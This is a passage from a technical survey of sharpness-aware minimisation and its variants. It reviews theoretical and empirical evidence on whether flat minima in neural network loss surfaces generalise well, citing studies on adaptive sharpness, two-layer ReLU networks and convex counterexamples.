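This argument proves that sharp minima can generalise well, but not that flat minima can generalise badly. Ordinary training also avoids extreme scales. For example, among weights with w₁w₂ = 1, weight decay favours (1, 1), which is also the flattest point. However, when SAM moves along a curve like w₁w₂ = 1 towards (1, 1), as in Si and Yun's example, λ_max falls but the predictions stay the same. Some of the drop in λ_max measured in real networks trained with SAM could likewise come from movement that doesn't change the predictions.

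### Measures that ignore rescaling

Adaptive SAM, which *ASAM* introduced, limits the relative change in each weight instead of the absolute change:

√( Σ (εᵢ/wᵢ)² ) ≤ ρ

A weight of 10 can then move 100 times as far as a weight of 0.1. Suppose a rescaling multiplies each weight by a positive factor without changing the function. Multiplying each entry of ε by the same factor as its weight gives a perturbation of the rescaled network with the same relative size and the same loss. The allowed perturbations of the two networks therefore match one to one, so the highest loss is the same for both. In the two-weight network with ρ = 0.05, the highest loss is now about 0.0026 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

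To derive the update, write εᵢ = |wᵢ|uᵢ, so that the limit becomes ‖u‖ ≤ ρ. The predicted rise in loss is then the sum of |wᵢ|gᵢuᵢ, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the best u points along the vector with entries |wᵢ|gᵢ. Converting back gives

ε̂ᵢ = ρ wᵢ²gᵢ / √( Σ (wⱼgⱼ)² )

The rest of the algorithm is the same as SAM's. Near the minimum (10, 0.1), the gradient points along (0.1, 10) or in the opposite direction. In the first case, SAM's perturbation is about (0.0005, 0.05), which changes the second weight by 50%. Adaptive SAM's is about (0.35, 0.0035), which changes both weights by 3.5%.

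The method adds 0.01 to each |wᵢ| for stability, so the invariance is only approximate. Its radius is also on a different scale from SAM's. The CIFAR-100 experiments used ρ = 1, which in a network with 36.5 million weights allows a typical relative change of only 0.02% per weight.

They then checked whether adaptive sharpness predicts the generalisation gap better than ordinary sharpness does, using networks trained with different batch sizes, learning rates, weight decay and dropout (which switches off random units during training). The rank correlation with the gap was 0.174 for ordinary sharpness and 0.636 for adaptive sharpness. Much of the difference came from weight decay. Among networks that differed only in weight decay, the correlation was −0.297 for ordinary sharpness and 0.534 for adaptive sharpness. Rescaling probably explains this, because weight decay shrinks the weights, and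 in layers followed by normalisation smaller weights raise the curvature without changing the predictions.

Adaptive SAM's advantage in test accuracy was much smaller. It beat SAM by 0.26 to 0.82 percentage points for seven of eight networks on CIFAR-100 (some runs of the eighth failed completely) and by 0.24 points for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The comparison slightly favours adaptive SAM, because the researchers searched for its best radius but took SAM's from Foret and colleagues.

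Adaptive sharpness leaves several problems unsolved. One is that some shifts of the biases (constants added to a unit's input) leave a ReLU network's function unchanged, and scaling by the size of the bias doesn't account for them. Adaptive SAM leaves the biases unscaled, which made little difference to accuracy.

The scale of the last layer is a more serious problem. Suppose a linear model with two classes gives the correct class a score of 5, so the loss is 0.0067, and the worst allowed change to the weights lowers the score by 10%. The loss then rises by 0.0043. Doubling all the weights raises the score to 10, and the same 10% change now raises the loss by only 0.00008. The model's predicted classes are the same, but its adaptive sharpness is about 55 times lower. One remedy is to divide the network's output scores by their standard deviation before computing the loss.

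Fisher SAM, which limits how much the predicted probabilities change, is another way to avoid sensitivity to rescaling the weights. Kim and colleagues prefer it to adaptive SAM, whose scaling they consider ad hoc and possibly harmful to the neighbourhood. When F is the exact Fisher matrix and ρ is small, networks that compute the same function have matching neighbourhoods.

With the squared mini-batch gradients that the practical version uses in place of F, the perturbation reduces to

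ε̂ᵢ = ρ / (√k gᵢ)

The weights with the smallest slopes would therefore move the furthest. Adding a small constant to the diagonal prevents extreme moves, but makes the neighbourhood depend on the scale of the weights again.

Both methods are designed to give the same sharpness to networks that compute the same function, but this alone would not show that sharpness predicts test error.

### Comparing trained networks

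Andriushchenko and Flammarion found, among ordinary trained networks, a counterexample to the claim that flatter minima generalise better. They compared SGD and SAM at batch sizes of 128 and 1,024 with the same weight decay, and every network fitted its training set perfectly. The network trained by SAM with large batches was flatter than the one trained by SGD with small batches, but its test error was higher, at 6.80% against 6.17% on CIFAR-10 and 28.31% against 25.06% on CIFAR-100. Sharpness correctly ranked SAM ahead of SGD at equal batch sizes, but no perturbation radius made it rank all the networks correctly.

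The experiments measured sharpness over groups of 128 examples, but smaller groups don't solve the problem. Two linear models with the same outputs on every training example have the same m-sharpness even when each group has one example (m = 1), however much their predictions differ on new data.

In a larger study, *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested adaptive sharpness on modern networks. They distinguished the strong claim that sharpness and test error rise and fall together from the weak claim that the flattest networks generalise well, even if some sharp ones do too. They compared only networks with the same architecture, measured sharpness on the same training images or sentences, and searched for the worst perturbation with about 20 gradient steps.

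| Networks | What varied | Rank correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout and similar settings | Near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, 71 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, epochs, augmentation and others | Not useful on ImageNet, negative on altered versions of it |
| 50 versions of BERT fine-tuned on sentence pairs | Random seed only | At most 0.04 |
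| 200 ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, SAM radius, augmentation | 0.30 or −0.36, depending on the measure |
| 200 vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | Same as above | As low as −0.68 |

CLIP is an image model pretrained on captioned pictures, and BERT is a language model. A negative correlation means that flatter networks had higher test error. Neither claim held in any of the settings. For BERT, sharpness was almost no help in telling good networks from bad ones, even though their error on one set of unusual sentence pairs ranged from 45% to 95%.

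Many of the ImageNet models did not fit their training data closely, so their sharpness could have reflected the slope of the loss instead of its curvature. The CIFAR-10 experiments were added for this reason and included only networks with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation settings, flatter networks had lower test error, but this relationship did not hold across different settings. Transformers did not show a strong positive correlation between sharpness and test error even when the settings were the same.

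"A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization" argues that sharpness mostly tracks training settings, especially the learning rate. Higher learning rates gave lower adaptive sharpness. For a ResNet trained from scratch, a high learning rate also tends to improve generalisation, so flatter networks seem to generalise better. When fine-tuning CLIP, a high learning rate destroys useful pretrained features, so the flatter networks do worse on altered images. Batch size, momentum and weight decay also affect the amount of noise in SGD, so earlier studies that varied them may have measured the same effect several times.

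These correlations don't show that lowering sharpness is useless, because the networks in each collection differ in many ways at once. But SAM is meant to lower sharpness while holding everything else fixed, and in the comparison at equal batch sizes its networks were both flatter and more accurate. The study does show that sharpness can't be used to pick the best network from a mixed collection.

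Andriushchenko and colleagues also show why one measure is unlikely to work for all data. They use a diagonal linear network in which each coefficient βᵢ is a product uᵢvᵢ. With uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and a suitable scaling, the average-direction sharpness of a perfect fit is proportional to the sum of the |βᵢ|, and the worst-direction sharpness to the largest |βᵢ|. Suppose (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both fit the training data:

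| Coefficients | Sum | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 8 | 2 |

The first solution is flatter on average and the second is flatter in the worst direction. The first is the better guess if only one input matters, and the second if all four matter equally. In a simulation where few inputs mattered, the measure that averages over directions had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss across 200 networks. Nobody knows which measure would suit photographs or text.

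The amount of training data can also reverse the relationship. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) takes solutions trained on different amounts of data and compares them on the loss surface of a small dataset. Solutions trained on more data generalise better but tend to look sharp on this surface. In the paper's high-dimensional experiments, no flat minimum generalised as well as these sharp ones, or as badly as the worst sharp ones. The paper explains this with the volume hypothesis, which holds that training finds flat minima because they occupy more of the weight space rather than because they generalise best.

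### Three outcomes in two-layer networks

Rescaling shows that sharp networks can generalise well, but SAM relies only on the flattest networks generalising well. Wen, Li and Ma (2023) tested this in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*. Each input is a list of d numbers, each randomly 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the first two. In the experiments, two-layer ReLU networks learned this task from 100 examples with d = 30.

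They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and trained with SAM on one example at a time, which, by their earlier theorem, lowers the trace. The result depended on small details of the network:

| Two-layer network | Do all the flattest perfect fits generalise? | Does SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No biases | Yes | Yes |
| Biases in the first layer | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
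| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

The middle column gives theorems, and the last column gives experimental results. The batch normalisation theorem also needs a specially structured training set, although SAM generalised without one.

A hidden unit with a bias can respond to one training example and no other input by cutting one corner off the cube of possible inputs. A network with one such unit per example fits the training set and outputs 0 everywhere else. There are over a billion possible inputs when d = 30, so the network is wrong on almost all of them.

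This memorising network is also as flat as a perfect fit can be. For squared error, the trace at a perfect fit is twice the average squared length of the output gradient. For a network with biases, that squared length is at least

2√(d + 1) × |y|

where y is the correct answer, here 1 or −1. The minimum trace is therefore 4√31 ≈ 22.3, and the memorising network reaches it. A network with four units, one for each combination of signs of the first two inputs, reaches the same value and makes no errors. Trace can't tell these two networks apart.

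Without biases, a hidden unit is active on about half of all inputs, since it is active on either x or −x unless it is inactive on both. It can't isolate one example, so the network would no longer be able to memorise the data this way. Wen and colleagues prove that, in this case, the flattest networks that fit the training data perfectly have small total weights and a population loss of roughly d/n or less, ignoring logarithms.

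In the experiment with biases, SAM reached a lower trace than gradient descent with weight decay but generalised much worse, and its test performance deteriorated after 4,000 epochs. Replacing ReLU with a smooth alternative gave a similar result.

The most puzzling case is layer normalisation, which divides the hidden activations by their overall length. The flattest solutions again include a memorising network, yet SAM found one that generalised almost perfectly. It did so even when the weight norm was limited to stop the network from lowering its sharpness just by growing its weights. Something other than low sharpness must explain why SAM found the good solution. These results come from small networks on one synthetic task, so they don't show which outcome to expect in a large image model.

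### Flat minima in convex problems

*Flat Minima and Generalization*, by Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, proves that flatness does not guarantee good generalisation even when the loss is convex and so has no separate valleys. Each example's loss is convex, never negative and β-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved. The paper defines flatness very strictly, requiring the loss to be exactly zero everywhere within some distance R of the minimum.

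**A flat minimum that fails.** Each example is a list of N = 2ⁿ random bits z₁, …, z_N, and there is one weight per bit plus an extra weight v. The loss on one example is

½ max(0, √(z₁w₁² + … + z_N w_N² + v²) − R)²

A bit of 0 makes the loss ignore the corresponding weight. The construction works as follows:

1. A given bit is 0 in all n training examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ bits, so the chance that at least one is always 0 is above 63%.
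2. Set the weight for that bit to 1 and the others to 0. The training loss is zero, and it stays zero under any perturbation of length up to R.
3. In a new example that bit is 1 with probability ½, so the population loss is ¼(1 − R)². At R = 0.2 this is 0.16.
4. Now set v = R and all other weights to 0. The loss is zero on every possible example, so the population loss is zero too. But increasing v by δ raises every loss by ½δ², which is the steepest rise that smoothness allows.

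In one problem, a flat minimum generalises badly and a sharp one generalises perfectly, but other flat minima, such as all weights equal to zero, also generalise perfectly. It is still unknown whether there are problems in which every flat minimum generalises badly.

**Descending the exact objective.** Perhaps an algorithm would avoid the bad flat minima. The paper analyses gradient descent that takes its gradient at the true worst nearby point instead of SAM's approximation. If the starting point is a distance D from a flat minimum and η is at most 1/(4β), then after T steps the average of the weights has a worst nearby training loss of at most

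D²/(ηT) + 4β max(ρ − R, 0)²

The algorithm therefore reaches a flat minimum when ρ is no more than slightly above R. But in some problems where ρ exceeds R by enough, the population loss is at least a constant times

η²(ρ − R)²T

The construction gives each weight T copies, and each example consists of bits equal to 1 or −1. A copy contributes to the loss only when its product with the bit is positive. With probability above one half, at least one bit position is 1 in every training example. The worst perturbation raises one copy of that position's weight, and the update then lowers the copy by η(ρ − R). The copy is now negative, which adds no loss on the training examples, so it stays there and the next step moves another copy. Half of all new examples have −1 in that position, and on those examples every negative copy adds to the loss.

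Suppose β = 1, η = 0.25, R = 0.1, ρ = 0.12 and T = 40,000. At the end, the highest training loss within distance ρ is 0.0002, but the population loss is about 0.2. Ordinary gradient descent and SGD have a population loss of order β/n in this setting. The guarantee for the sharpness-aware method, with T = n and η around 1/β, is of order

β/n + βρ²n

With ρ = 0.05 and n = 50,000, ρ²n is 125, so the second term makes the guarantee useless.

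SAM's training loss satisfies the same upper bound as the exact method's, but its solution need not be flat. The paper's example is the loss ½ max(0, w)², which is zero for every negative w. If SAM starts at w = 0, it never moves because the gradient there is zero. The highest loss within distance ρ of that point is ½ρ², although perfectly flat points lie just to the left.

That example relies on an unlucky starting point, but SAM also fails from an ordinary one. Starting at w = 1 with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.05, SAM moves left until it crosses the edge at w = 0, then stops within 0.005 of it. The worst nearby loss there is at least 0.0010, compared with 0.00125 at the edge. Descent on the exact objective continues towards w = −0.05, where the worst nearby loss is zero.

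SAM can also generalise badly. For R = 0, the paper constructs a problem where SAM's population loss is at least a constant times η²ρ²T if ηρ ≤ 1/(2√T). A tiny term in the loss gives the first gradient a harmful direction. SAM divides by ‖g‖, so even this tiny gradient produces a perturbation of full length ρ, and the update moves a harmful weight by about ηρ. The problem links the weights in a chain, so each move leads to the next.

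These worst-case constructions are far from real networks. They need at least 2ⁿ weights, which is more than 10¹⁵ for 50 training examples, while a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 has about 730 weights per example. In the proof for the exact objective, several perturbations maximise the loss at each step, and the algorithm always picks the harmful one. The results therefore don't imply that SAM will hurt a real network, and its gains on image tasks are well established. They do rule out a general theorem that flat minima generalise well without further assumptions about the data or the network, even for convex losses and perfectly flat minima.

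### Gradient noise instead of sharpness

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sharpness*, propose nonuniformity as an alternative to sharpness for identifying minima that generalise well. They define it by the size and structure of the gradient noise. They report that among minima of similar sharpness, stochastic optimisers tend to reach those with lower nonuniformity. They also prove that the expected generalisation gap is positively correlated with the size of the noise. In their experiments, nonuniformity predicted generalisation better than sharpness did, especially in transformers, and training guided by nonuniformity outperformed training guided by flatness.

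This fits the evidence that m-SAM works better with small groups, which strengthen its penalty on gradient noise. But noise and sharpness are hard to separate in a classifier that fits its training data closely, because the covariance of its gradients is close to the Hessian. They can differ more in networks that fit less closely, as many of the ImageNet transformers did.
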